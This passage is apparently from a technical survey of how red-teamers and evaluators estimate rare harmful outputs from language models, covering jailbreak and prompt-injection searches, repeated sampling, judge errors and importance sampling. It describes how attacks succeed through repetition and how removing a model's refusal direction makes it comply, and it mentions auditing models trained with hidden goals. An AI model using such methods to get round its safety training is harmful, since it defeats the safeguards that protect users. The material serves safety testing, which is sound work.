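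The objection does not apply to deliberate attacks, because attackers choose their prompts regardless of how often those prompts occur naturally. The relevant risk is the worst case over the prompts they can find. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) apply this reasoning to prompt injection in *AutoPI*, arguing that a model has to resist every technique because an attacker needs only one that works. They also say that their success rates neither estimate real-world risk nor bound what other attackers could do. Their search program knows the user's task and gets hundreds of tries, advantages few real attackers would have. A found prompt is therefore direct evidence about misuse, but the objection still applies to accidents in ordinary use unless the search has taken likelihood into account.

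### What a failed search shows

A failed search for harmful prompts is much weaker evidence about a model's safety than a successful one, because a different method might have succeeded. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* compares six methods on a version of Llama 3 8B that its developers had trained to resist attacks. Five succeeded on at most 2% of the test requests, so a tester who had run only those five might have called the model safe. The sixth, which used a diffusion language model to fill in a prompt for a desired answer, succeeded on 88%. Zou and colleagues found a similar gap between methods when they tried to make Vicuna produce 100 exact harmful strings. Two earlier optimisers succeeded on none, a third on 25 and their own on 88.

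Planting a flaw in a model lets researchers measure how often a search misses it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* tested an investigator agent on a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. The agent could prompt the model and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. It found the goal in only 13% of its runs, and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

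These rates show how weak the evidence from a failed run is. Suppose an auditor initially puts the probability that a model has such a flaw at 50%, and the agent never raises a false alarm. One failed run with a 13% detection rate lowers that probability to 47%, and one failed run of the parallel version lowers it to 37%. Ten failed single runs would lower it to 20% if the runs were independent, but copies of one agent probably miss some of the same flaws, so the true figure is probably higher.

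A search can also try a prompt that makes the model misbehave and still miss it. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* explains that an attack technique may fail thousands of times in testing and still work after a million attempts in deployment. If a prompt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a harmful output, a search that draws one output per prompt will nearly always discard it.

A failed search is informative if the testers report what they searched. Perez and colleagues treat a clean result as evidence of low risk on the distribution of test cases they generated, and the mathematics supports this. If 3,000 independent draws from a prompt-writer all fail to make the model misbehave, testers can be 95% confident that the prompt-writer's success rate per draw is below about 0.1%, but they learn nothing about prompts it never writes.

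A search's failure to find attacks is also stronger evidence of a model's robustness when the search has a good record. GPT-Red had found working attacks on every earlier GPT-5 model, so its success rate of under 4% against GPT-5.6, on scenarios like those of the 2025 competition, is a real sign of improvement. The evidence is weaker because OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6, so the model was better prepared for GPT-Red than for any other attacker. Testing a search on models with planted flaws avoids this problem. *AuditBench* (2026) tests investigator agents this way, with 16 runs for each combination of model and tools because a single run is too unreliable.

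### Different searches find different failures

Testers may also learn little from the prompts one method finds about the failures another would find. Damianakis and Psounis cite a comparison of two versions of ASPIRE, another red-teaming system. The version that only refined promising attacks succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while the version that only tried new approaches succeeded 40.0% of the time but found 81. They also cite a Google test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general search in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the search was restricted to one technique. The general search could also use that technique, but evidently did not make full use of it.

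According to *RedTopic* (2025), most methods that choose their own topics have high success rates but cover few subjects. The instructions given to the attacking model also affect the results. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) kept the attacking model and algorithm fixed and varied only the written instructions, over 22,500 attacks on five models. Examples of harm in the instructions were associated with higher success rates, and definitions of harm with lower ones. Naming a risk very broadly or very precisely worked better than something in between. They conclude that designers decide the range of risks an exercise covers, often without realising it.

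However, failures found by different methods do overlap. After training that included GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack in the 2025 competition's dataset, apart from one that the researchers attributed to a grading error. Those attacks were written against older models, so people writing new ones against GPT-5.6 might do better. But training on machine-found failures would have been unlikely to help with human-found ones if the two had nothing in common.

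Testers can also run several methods and pool the results. When the investigator agents tried to make Llama-3.1 8B endorse common misconceptions, each training round alone succeeded on about 84% or 85% of the misconceptions, and three rounds together succeeded on 93%. Some of that gain comes from having 75 tries instead of 25.

A more systematic approach is to list the known techniques and try them all. The search by Damianakis and Psounis works through 132 varieties of prompt injection, grouped into 34 techniques, and then refines the attempts that fail. Against the open model Qwen3.6-35B, it got more than 90% of the techniques to work at least once, while no rival method got beyond 65%. Damianakis and Psounis used the same list to guide their search and to score the results, which favours their method, but they labelled every method's attacks by the same procedure and also checked variety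 with measures that don't use the list. The score still counts only techniques that someone has already described. Wallace and colleagues similarly caution, in comparing GPT-Red with human red-teamers, that the humans may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red never tries.

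## Asking the same question many times

Prompt searches usually draw only one or a few outputs per prompt, so they discard most prompts that fail only occasionally. The simplest way to catch those failures is to send the same prompt hundreds or thousands of times at a temperature above zero and have a judge score every output. This requires no attack and no access to the model's weights, but each output must be newly generated. Some systems store an output and return it when they receive the same prompt again, so *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) checks for this before estimating failure rates.

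### Ten thousand answers to each request

Angell and colleagues took 313 requests for harmful help from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. One request was for help writing an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. They sent the requests as written, without a jailbreak (wording designed to get round a model's safety training). For each request, they collected one greedy output and then 10,000 outputs at temperature 1.0 from each of five open models. The table shows the share of requests with at least one harmful output.

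| Model | One greedy output | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Four of the five models look almost equally safe when judged by one greedy output. After 10,000 samples, Llama-3.1-8B has failed on about four times as many requests as Olmo-3-7B. The two tests differ in randomness as well as in the number of outputs, because greedy decoding isn't random. But the share of requests on which models failed also rose steadily as the researchers drew more samples at the same temperature.

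The ranking of the models changed too. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B until about 1,000 samples per request, and to more requests after that. A tester who stopped at 100 samples would have picked Llama-3.1-8B as the safer model. The reversal suggests that more requests have a query risk above roughly one in 1,000 with Qwen2.5-7B, while more have a risk somewhat below that with Llama-3.1-8B.

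If 10,000 answers to a request are all clean, we can be 95% confident that its query risk is below about three in 10,000, but the request may still be unsafe.

These figures also depend on the rest of the prompt. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) drew 25 answers to each of the same 313 requests from a version of Qwen2.5-7B. One judge found at least one failure on 57 requests when the prompt had no safety instructions, and on 6 when it included a basic one. A product whose developer adds such instructions may therefore fail on fewer requests than the model alone.

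### Why the average risk does not predict the curve

For a single prompt, the chance of at least one bad output in N draws is 1 − (1 − Q)^N, where Q is its query risk. For a test set of K prompts, the expected share with at least one bad output is the average of these chances:

S(N) = (1/K) × Σ_i [1 − (1 − Q_i)^N]

It is tempting to put the average risk into the formula for one prompt, but this works only if every prompt has the same risk. Here are three imaginary test sets, each with an average query risk of 1%:

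| Query risks in the test set | 1 draw | 10 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on every prompt | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 100% on one prompt in 100, zero on the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 90.1% on one prompt in 100, 0.1% on the rest | 1% | 2.0% | 10% | 64% |

Sampling one response per prompt cannot distinguish a set of prompts with equal risks of failure from a set with uneven risks and the same average. When each prompt is sampled repeatedly, the share of prompts that fail at least once is always lower in the uneven set, because further failures on a prompt that has already failed do not add to the count.

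Real test sets mix easy and hard requests. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalysed results on 159 harmful requests from Best-of-N jailbreaking, which randomly changes letters and capitalisation in a request for each try. For each request, the chance of still having no success fell exponentially with the number of tries, as the formula predicts. Averaged over the requests, it fell much more slowly for most models, roughly as a power of the number of tries, because the attack succeeds early on the easy requests and the ones left have lower and lower success rates. Llama 3 8B was an exception because the attack eventually worked on every request, leaving no very resistant ones to slow the average decline.

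Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) turn this into a forecast in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They assume that the success rates of different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. For large N, the share of requests that have not yet failed is then approximately

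1 − S(N) ≈ C × N^(−α)

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. The parameter α describes how many requests have success rates close to zero. The smaller it is, the more such requests there are and the more slowly the curve rises. Suppose 40% of requests have not failed after 100 tries. With α = 0.4, about 16% will remain after 1,000 tries, and with α = 0.2, about 25%.

To test the forecast, Feng and colleagues made 100 tries per request and predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, their predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into the formula, was off by 12.0 points. It predicts that any request with no success in 100 tries will never succeed.

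They also found a reversal between attacks, like the one between Llama and Qwen. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly altering the letters of a request did worse than a trained attack model on the first try but had overtaken it by the 15th. Each try in these experiments samples a new attack prompt as well as a new output, so the success rates reflect variation in both. The forecast also relies on the Beta curve holding for risks too small to measure in 100 tries. It held for a tenfold extrapolation, but a forecast for a million tries would be much less reliable.

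*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that estimates of the failure rate settle after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt, and suggests that testers could stop once they do. That is sensible for prompts that fail often, but a prompt with a query risk of one in 10,000 has a 99.5% chance of producing no bad output in 50 samples, so its estimate would settle at zero.

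### Keeping the answers that differ

Repeated sampling is wasteful because most of the outputs are refusals that say nearly the same thing. Hajra and colleagues try to avoid paying for all of them with a method they call Progressive Diverse Population Sampling. It relies on two observations: harmful answers usually differ in meaning from refusals, and the first few dozen tokens often show which kind of answer is coming. The version that produces 16 outputs works as follows:

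1. The program samples 1,024 beginnings of 64 tokens each for the same prompt.
2. It keeps 256 of them, chosen to be both likely under the model and different from one another.
3. It extends each of the 256 by 64 tokens and keeps 64, chosen in the same way.
4. It extends those by 128 tokens and keeps 16.
5. It extends the last 16 by up to 256 tokens, which gives full answers of up to 512 tokens.

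At each selection, the program looks for the set A of partial answers that maximises

average quality of A + λ × average distance between pairs in A

The quality of a partial answer is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so longer answers are not penalised. The program measures the distance between two partial answers by averaging the model's internal activations over each one and taking the angle between the averages. The weight λ, which the researchers set to 64, controls how much variety counts. Checking every possible set would take too long, so the program adds one answer at a time, choosing the one that raises the total most. This method always reaches at least half the best possible total.

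The program selects beginnings without using a judge. If 950 of the 1,024 beginnings are similar refusals, keeping many of them would lower the average distance, so the program drops most of them and keeps more of the unusual ones. In principle, it can therefore keep kinds of harmful answer that a judge would have missed, although the researchers still used a judge to count the successes.

Across four models and four sets of 100 harmful requests, the method's average success rate with 16 outputs per request was 0.83, against 0.45 for ordinary sampling. With 64 outputs, the rates were 0.96 and 0.70. Drawing 1,024 full answers beat the 64-output version by no more than a percentage point, and the 64-output version took only 8% to 29% as long.

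Comparing at equal numbers of outputs overstates the method's advantage, because the method also generates hundreds of beginnings that it later drops. If every answer runs to 512 tokens, the 16-output version generates about 11 times as many tokens as 16 ordinary samples, and the 64-output version about three times as many as 64. A fairer comparison for the 64-output version would be with about 208 ordinary samples, which use the same number of tokens. Hajra and colleagues do not report a result for 208 samples, but it should lie between the 0.70 for 64 samples and the 0.97 for 1,024. The 64-output version does use fewer tokens than 1,024 samples, but its advantage over ordinary sampling at equal numbers of tokens is probably smaller than the 26-point gap at equal numbers of outputs.

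The selected answers were also more varied. For Qwen2.5-7B on one set of requests, the average distance in meaning between harmful outputs was 0.47, against 0.31 for ordinary sampling. Diverse beam search, an older method that penalises repeated tokens across parallel answers, scored 0.24 and mostly changed the wording. Raising its penalty on another model produced more empty answers and fewer successes.

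The method needs access to the model's internal activations, although Hajra and colleagues suggest that a second, open model could stand in. It will also do poorly when harmful answers resemble harmless ones, which might happen when a confident answer contains one dangerous error. It also cannot select a harmful beginning that isn't among the first 1,024. On the larger Qwen3-32B, even 1,024 full samples succeeded on only 56% of requests, and the 64-output version succeeded on 43%.

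Testers also cannot estimate the query risk directly from the results, because the selection is designed to favour unusual answers. If 10 of the 64 outputs are harmful, the query risk could still be far below 10 in 64. The method is good for finding harmful outputs, but measuring how often they occur requires ordinary sampling, or a sampler whose bias the tester can calculate and correct.

### False alarms add up as well

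In all these success rates, a request counts as failed if the judge flags any of its outputs, so each extra draw gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a prompt never produces a bad output and the judge wrongly flags a fraction f of good ones. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in N draws is 1 − (1 − f)^N, the same formula as for real failures.

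Even a judge that wrongly flags only one in 10,000 safe outputs will flag 63% of entirely safe prompts at least once when 10,000 outputs are sampled per prompt.

The measured success rate depends heavily on the judge, even with 100 draws per request. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, unchanged, 100 times each. A check for standard refusal phrases counted a success on 100% of the requests, a trained classifier on 80%, and a language model with written scoring instructions on 50%. One of the researchers read the outputs informally and estimated about 42%. Some of the outputs that passed as harmful were incoherent text containing words from the request. All three judges had scored the model at zero when it answered each request once, so even the lower figures show that repeated asking has a large effect.

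When failures are rare, two judges can agree on nearly every answer and still disagree about which ones are harmful. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, two judges agreed on 98.85% of the answers given under the basic safety instruction, but one flagged answers to 6 requests and the other flagged answers to 16. Nearly all of the agreement was on answers that neither judge flagged. The published counts imply that at least one judge flagged roughly 119 answers, and that both flagged only about 29 of them.

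*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had people check 6,642 outputs that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful, mostly from attacks on four open models. Angell and colleagues used the same judge, but with a threshold of 0.75 instead of 0.5. People rated 1,437 of the outputs harmful and 5,205 harmless. (The percentages printed beside these counts are swapped relative to them, but the counts fit the paper's statement that fewer outputs received higher harm ratings.) Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these outputs. Judges in general do better than this result suggests, because StrongREJECT had already removed the easy refusals.

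Best-of-N jailbreaking, with up to 10,000 tries per request, had the largest drop in success rate after the correction for false alarms. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate according to the judge and the lowest after the correction. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged outputs per request instead of stopping at the first. With one false alarm per 10,000 outputs, a safe prompt has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 10,000 draws, but only a 0.4% chance of five or more. However, a prompt with a true query risk of one in 10,000 will usually fall short of five as well. Requiring several flagged outputs also fails if the judge misreads the same kind of harmless answer every time. Adding more judges may not help, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* found cases where judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

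Reading the flagged outputs is more reliable and often practical. With 313 requests, 10,000 outputs sampled for each, and one false alarm per 10,000 outputs, there would be about 313 false alarms per model, which one person could read in a few days.

Judge error could explain the lowest figure in the 10,000-sample study but probably not the highest ones. If Olmo-3-7B had never given a harmful answer, a judge with a false-positive rate of about two in 100,000 would still have flagged at least one answer to 17.9% of the requests. A higher rate would have flagged more, so if the judge was equally reliable on all five models, false positives alone could account for at most 17.9% of requests on any model, far below the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. That assumption may not hold, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges' accuracy varies from model to model.

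Selecting for variety may produce more false alarms, since unusual text is harder to judge. Hajra and colleagues print several examples to show the range of unsafe answers, and one is a garbled first-person passage with no usable instructions.

### Users, attackers and agents

Even when a person has confirmed that an output is harmful, its existence is weak evidence that the model is unsafe, because a model that gives every token some probability will eventually produce any text. Nguyen and colleagues have stronger evidence, since their model produced harmful answers within 100 tries under common default settings that exclude the least likely tokens. They suggest that safety training makes harmful answers less probable without removing the model's ability to write them, though they leave open how much of the effect comes from incoherent outputs that the judge wrongly labels harmful.

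How much a query risk of one in 10,000 matters depends on who samples the outputs and what happens to them. An ordinary user asks once and reads the first answer, so the chance of a bad output is 0.01%, although a service with a million such users a day would still produce about 100 bad outputs. But few people send the StrongREJECT requests by accident, so the results on them are mainly evidence about misuse.

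An attacker can keep asking and needs only one success. If each query has a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding, 30,000 tries give a 95% chance of at least one success. But the attacker also has to find the useful answer among thousands of refusals, and an automatic judge will raise false alarms for attackers just as it does for testers. The company providing the model may also notice the requests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly because sending harmful requests often got accounts suspended. Someone who has the model's weights doesn't face this obstacle, but also has less reason to keep asking, because they can alter the model to comply far more often.

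Some attackers need a prompt that works reliably, for instance to build a service on it. *The Great Pretender* (2026) therefore counts an attack as successful only if all k tries succeed, which has probability Q^k for a single prompt with query risk Q. A prompt with a query risk of 1% has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, but only a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding on three out of three. If an attack scores high on succeeding at least once but low on succeeding every time, the attacker is relying on repetition.

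Agents that take irreversible actions are the most worrying case because they act on whatever output they sample, so a bad output can do damage without anyone selecting it. If an agent makes 50 decisions a day, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of deleting something it cannot restore, the chance of at least one such deletion within 200 days is 63%. The chance of at least one failure is the right measure here because later good decisions do not undo the damage.

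*BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that use software tools, ran each test set-up several times. For every model, the share of set-ups with at least one unsafe completed task rose with the number of runs. Many of the vulnerable set-ups failed within the first few runs, while a smaller group failed only when the agent took a less common path. A real agent rarely meets exactly the same situation twice, so predicting how often something will go wrong requires averaging the risk measured on each set-up over the situations the agent will face.

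## Drawing rare bad outputs deliberately

Sampling the same prompt repeatedly takes too long when bad outputs are very rare. A sampler biased towards bad outputs finds them much sooner, but it produces some far too often and others too rarely. To estimate how often the model under test would produce them, the tester has to know how strong the bias is for each output and correct for it.

### The distribution to aim for

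Such a sampler can aim for either of the low-reward distributions that Zhao and colleagues define, the exponential version or the threshold version:

σ_β(y | x) = p(y | x) × e^(−β·r(x, y)) / Z_β(x)

σ_η(y | x) = p(y | x) × 1[r(x, y) < η] / Z_η(x)

The term 1[r(x, y) < η] is the judge's verdict J(x, y). Z_β(x) and Z_η(x) make the probabilities add up to one, and Z_η(x) is also the query risk Q(x).

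In the exponential version, β has to grow as failures get rarer. Suppose nearly all outputs have a reward of 3 and one in a million has a reward of −5. The bad output then makes up 0.3% of the distribution at β = 1 and 90% at β = 2. In limited tests, Zhao and colleagues got better results with the exponential version. They suspect this is because it always pushes a sampler towards lower rewards, while the threshold version gives no guidance until a sample falls below the threshold.

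Both formulas include p(y | x), the model's probability of writing the output. Without this factor, the threshold version would give every low-reward text the same chance of being drawn. Almost all possible texts are meaningless, so the sampler would return random tokens with perhaps an offensive word among them. A judge might flag such text, but the model would almost never write it. With the factor, if one of two equally bad outputs is twice as probable under the model, it is drawn twice as often.

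### Importance sampling

Sampling the model and keeping only the bad outputs draws from the threshold version exactly, but this is the slow method that testers want to avoid. Importance sampling draws from a proposal q instead and corrects for the difference. The derivation multiplies and divides each term of the query risk by q(y | x):

Q(x) = Σ_y p(y | x) · J(x, y) = Σ_y q(y | x) × [p(y | x) / q(y | x)] × J(x, y)

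The last sum is an average over outputs drawn from q, so a tester can estimate it from N such outputs:

Q̂(x) = (1/N) × Σ_i w_i · J(x, y_i), where w_i = p(y_i | x) / q(y_i | x)

The importance weight w_i is small when the proposal produces an output much more often than the model does. The estimate is right on average as long as the proposal can produce every bad output that the model can.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible bad outputs, an insult that the model writes 8 times in 100,000 and a threat that it writes twice in 100,000. The query risk is 0.0001. A proposal writes the insult 19% of the time and the threat 1% of the time, so the insult has a weight of 0.00008/0.19, or about 0.00042, and the threat has a weight of 0.00002/0.01, or 0.002. In 500 draws the tester can expect about 95 insults and 5 threats, which gives

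(95 × 0.00042 + 5 × 0.002) / 500 ≈ 0.0001

The standard error, the typical size of the random error, is about 11% of the true value. With 500 plain draws from the model, it would be about 450%. Around 95% of such runs contain no bad output and give an estimate of zero, and nearly all the others give 0.002, which is 20 times too high. Matching the proposal's accuracy would take about 785,000 plain draws.

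A self-normalised form of importance sampling shows what the bad outputs are like. It needs only the top line of the target distribution, which is σ without the unknown Z:

w̃_i = σ̃(y_i | x) / q(y_i | x), and the share of output i is w̃_i / Σ_j w̃_j

In the example, the proposal's bad outputs are 95% insults and 5% threats. Self-normalising changes these shares to 80% and 20%, matching the model's. A tester can pick outputs at random according to the new shares and treat them as approximate draws from the low-reward distribution. The method is biased when the sample is small. With a single draw, that output's share is always 100%, so the tester gets whatever the proposal produced.

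Both forms can fail without warning. Suppose the proposal still writes the insult 19% of the time but writes the threat only once in a million outputs. The estimate is still right on average, but 99.95% of runs with 500 draws never contain the threat. The estimate from those runs is about 0.00008, which leaves out a fifth of the risk. The tester sees about 95 bad outputs with identical weights and calculates a standard error of 9%, so the result looks more precise than the better proposal's. In the other one in 2,000 runs, a threat appears with a weight of 20, and the estimate jumps to about 0.04, or 400 times the true value.

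### Coverage and realism

Write p_bad for the model's distribution over bad outputs and q_bad for the distribution of the bad outputs that the proposal writes. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and it gives different answers in the two directions:

Forward: KL(p_bad ‖ q_bad) = Σ_y p_bad(y) × log[p_bad(y) / q_bad(y)]

Reverse: KL(q_bad ‖ p_bad) = Σ_y q_bad(y) × log[q_bad(y) / p_bad(y)]

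Xun and colleagues measure coverage with forward KL, which averages over the model's real failures and is high when the proposal rarely produces some of them. They measure realism with reverse KL, which averages over the proposal's own bad outputs and is high when the model would rarely produce them. Both are zero when the two distributions match.

The table adds a piece of gibberish to the example. The judge flags it, but the model writes it only once in 10^15 outputs. Proposals A and B, the two from above, write it as rarely as the model does, while Proposal C writes it 90% of the time.

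| Proposal | Insult | Threat | Gibberish | Standard error, 500 draws | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19% | 1% | almost 0 | 11% | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| B | 19% | 0.0001% | almost 0 | 894% | 1.93 | 0.22 |
| C | 8% | 2% | 90% | 13% | 2.30 | 22.5 |

C's unweighted outputs give a very false picture of the model. But the importance weights reduce the gibberish's contribution to almost nothing, and the remaining 50 or so real failures are in the right proportions, so C estimates the query risk nearly as well as A. Weights can't fix B in the same way, because they can't add a threat that the proposal never generated.

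Yang and colleagues split the error into two parts. If s is the share of the proposal's outputs that are bad, then

(relative standard error)² = (1/N) × [(1 − s)/s + χ²/s]

where χ² is a third measure of mismatch, equal to the average of p_bad(y)/q_bad(y) over the model's bad outputs, minus one. The (1 − s)/s term is the cost of drawing good outputs, and χ²/s is the cost of drawing bad ones in the wrong proportions. For proposal A the terms are 4 and about 2.4. For B they are about 4.3 and 40,000. Forward KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio, which softens extreme values, so B's forward KL of 1.93 gives little hint of how large its error can be.

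Coverage is also hard to measure from the proposal's own outputs, since the outputs that matter most are the ones it doesn't produce. Yang and colleagues simulated a proposal that undersampled one side of the bad region. Most batches of samples missed that side entirely and gave estimates of χ² that were far too low, while their estimates of reverse KL were close to the true value. A tester can therefore detect poor realism much more easily than poor coverage. To check coverage reliably, the tester needs real failures drawn from the model itself.

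### Proposals made from the model under test

The model under test is a natural starting point for a proposal, because an altered copy of it will still write in much the same way. Angell and colleagues alter the model without training it, by changing its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes. To find a "refusal direction", they average the activations over 128 harmful requests and subtract the average over 128 harmless ones. They do this at many places in the model and choose the direction that, when removed, makes the model comply with harmful requests while changing little else. They then run the model with part of that direction removed from its activations. For sycophancy and made-up facts, they instead add the difference in activations between responses that show the trait and responses that don't.

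Stronger steering produces more bad outputs but also makes the steered model write less like the original. Small differences add up, because the weight of an output is the product of the weights of its tokens:

w(y) = Π_t p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_t₋₁) / q(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_t₋₁)

If the proposal assigns each token in a 100-token output a probability 5% higher than the model does, its probability for the whole output is about 130 times the model's.

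Angell and colleagues limit the weights in two ways. They blend the models at every token, using a weighted average of the two probabilities with α on the original model and 1 − α on the steered one, so no token can have a weight above 1/α. They can also let the steered model write only the first few tokens and then switch to the original, after which every token has a weight of 1. If α is one half and the switch comes after ten tokens, no output can have a weight above 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Switching works for refusals because a model that has begun to comply usually continues to.

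To choose the steering strength, the blend and the switching point, they generate outputs under randomly chosen settings and weight the harmful ones. They pick the setting that gives those harmful outputs the highest weighted average log-probability, which is an estimate of the setting with the lowest forward KL. They choose the setting using a tenth of the requests and apply it to all of them.

The resulting estimates matched those from 10,000 plain samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a risk of around one in 10,000 for a query. On 20 leading questions designed to bring out sycophancy and 20 designed to bring out made-up facts, the advantage over plain sampling was largest where the behaviour was rarest.

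However, the comparison on harmful requests left out every request that produced nothing harmful in 10,000 plain draws. For Olmo-3-7B that would be about four requests in five, so the comparison shows little about the rarest failures. Angell and colleagues report some tiny estimates, including a query risk of 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 on a request for ways to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. At that risk, plain sampling would produce about one harmful answer per 200 billion draws. But a proposal that missed the most likely harmful answers could also produce an estimate that small, and nobody could tell from the number alone whether this had happened.

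Steering also requires examples of the behaviour, which are hard to get when it is very rare. Yang and colleagues avoid this by training the proposal with a stand-in for the failure, called a surrogate. Suppose the failure is that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes important data. The agent must issue a delete command to do this, so training can raise the probability of that command long before a complete failure has occurred. The proposal wastes some draws on harmless outputs if the surrogate is too broad, and may neglect whole kinds of failure if it is too narrow, as B does with the threat. The training program also penalises the proposal for moving away from the original model, and adjusts the penalty when a few outputs start to dominate the weights.

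They tested this on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a version of Gemma 2 (about 2.6 billion), using events whose probabilities they could establish independently. When the event was the appearance of particular tokens, with a probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. On GPT-2, 128 draws from a trained proposal usually gave an estimate within a factor of about 16 for events rarer than 10⁻⁷. That margin is wide, but 128 plain draws would almost certainly have given an estimate of zero. Researchers have yet to show whether they can find equally good surrogates for deception or dangerous advice, where no particular word has to appear.

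### Guiding outputs while the model writes them

Other methods check partial outputs along the way and put more effort into the ones that seem to be heading towards failure. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), Zhao and others adapted an older statistical technique to do this. Sequential Monte Carlo writes many outputs in parallel, and at intervals it drops unpromising ones and copies promising ones. A "twist" function ψ scores how promising each partial output is, and the sampler picks the next token a with probability proportional to

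p(a | x, y₁, …, y_t₋₁) × ψ(y₁, …, y_t₋₁, a)

Ideally, ψ would be the probability that the model, continuing normally, produces a bad output. Suppose 1% of answers begin with compliance, and 0.9% of those turn out bad. The rest begin with a refusal, and one in 100,000 of those turns out bad. About 90% of all bad outputs then begin with compliance. The ideal twist makes the sampler begin with compliance equally often, and using it until the answer is complete draws exactly from the low-reward distribution.

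Yang and colleagues point out that the ideal twist's value before the first token is the query risk itself, so calculating the twist is as hard as the original problem. Researchers therefore train a network to approximate it, which works poorly if the training samples contain no bad outputs. Xun and colleagues describe a 2026 successor, Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo, that avoids this problem by using a classifier's score as a curriculum. Training begins with outputs that score slightly higher than usual and moves on to higher scores as the sampler improves. If one output in ten passed each level on average, six levels would reach a one-in-a-million failure. The method requires a score that rises gradually as an output gets closer to failure, and many failures have no such score.

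*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) instead borrows its method from molecular physics. The method uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which makes a long series of random changes to an output and accepts or rejects each one. It samples this way from several distributions with different amounts of bias, then combines the samples into one estimate. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events with known probabilities, it found none of those rarer than about one in 100,000. They attribute this to its reliance on local changes, which make it hard to reach kinds of failure unlike any found so far.

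In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample every token from the model under test with its normal probabilities, without using a proposal. The program only decides which partial outputs to continue. Suppose it starts 1,000 outputs, each with a weight of 0.001, and pauses them after 20 tokens, when 990 look like refusals and 10 look like compliance. It then continues 500 outputs from each group, selecting the refusals at random and making about 50 copies of each compliant beginning. To keep each group's total weight the same, it gives each refusal a weight of 0.99/500, or 0.00198, and each compliant copy a weight of 0.01/500, or 0.00002.

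The model then continues all 1,000, with fresh random draws for every copy. If 1% of the compliant beginnings end badly, about five bad outputs will appear, and their weights add up to a query risk of 0.0001. Plain sampling would have continued only the original 10, with about a 10% chance of producing any bad output.

The estimate is right on average no matter how the program forms the groups, because the copying never changes a group's total weight. Poor grouping only makes the estimate noisier. In the best version, the program groups very short beginnings by the model's activations, since a judge can tell little from a few words, and later switches to grouping by the judge's score.

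In one test, a small model continued a children's story about a girl and a mysterious cabinet, and a toxic continuation counted as a failure. Each method had 14,336 samples and ran 40 times. The best Weighted Ensemble version was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. Grouping by the judge's score alone was 0.38 times as efficient as plain sampling, and grouping at random was 0.18 times as efficient. Liu and colleagues do not give an efficiency figure for the two methods they compared against, twisted sequential Monte Carlo and the steered proposals of Angell and colleagues. Applying the same calculation to the published spread of those methods' estimates gives about 0.5 and 0.6, so both would have been less efficient than plain sampling on this prompt.

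Liu and colleagues also compare each method's average estimate with a reference value of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, and their best versions come within 1% to 4% of it. But the reference is uncertain by nearly 30%, because it comes from about a million plain draws, which at that rate means only 13 toxic stories. On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, Weighted Ensemble came closer to the reference than the other two methods in the three categories shown in the main results. Two of those categories had query risks of about 3% and 4%, which plain sampling can measure easily.

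Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage when testers change their definition of harm. Liu and colleagues reused samples collected under a strict definition of toxicity to estimate the risk under a looser one, where the true risk was about 2.9 in 10,000. The Weighted Ensemble samples that relied on activations gave estimates within about 2% of this figure. Samples from the two proposals gave estimates about 60% too low, because the proposals concentrated on outputs that met the strict definition and rarely produced those that met only the looser one.

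### A benchmark of one billion responses

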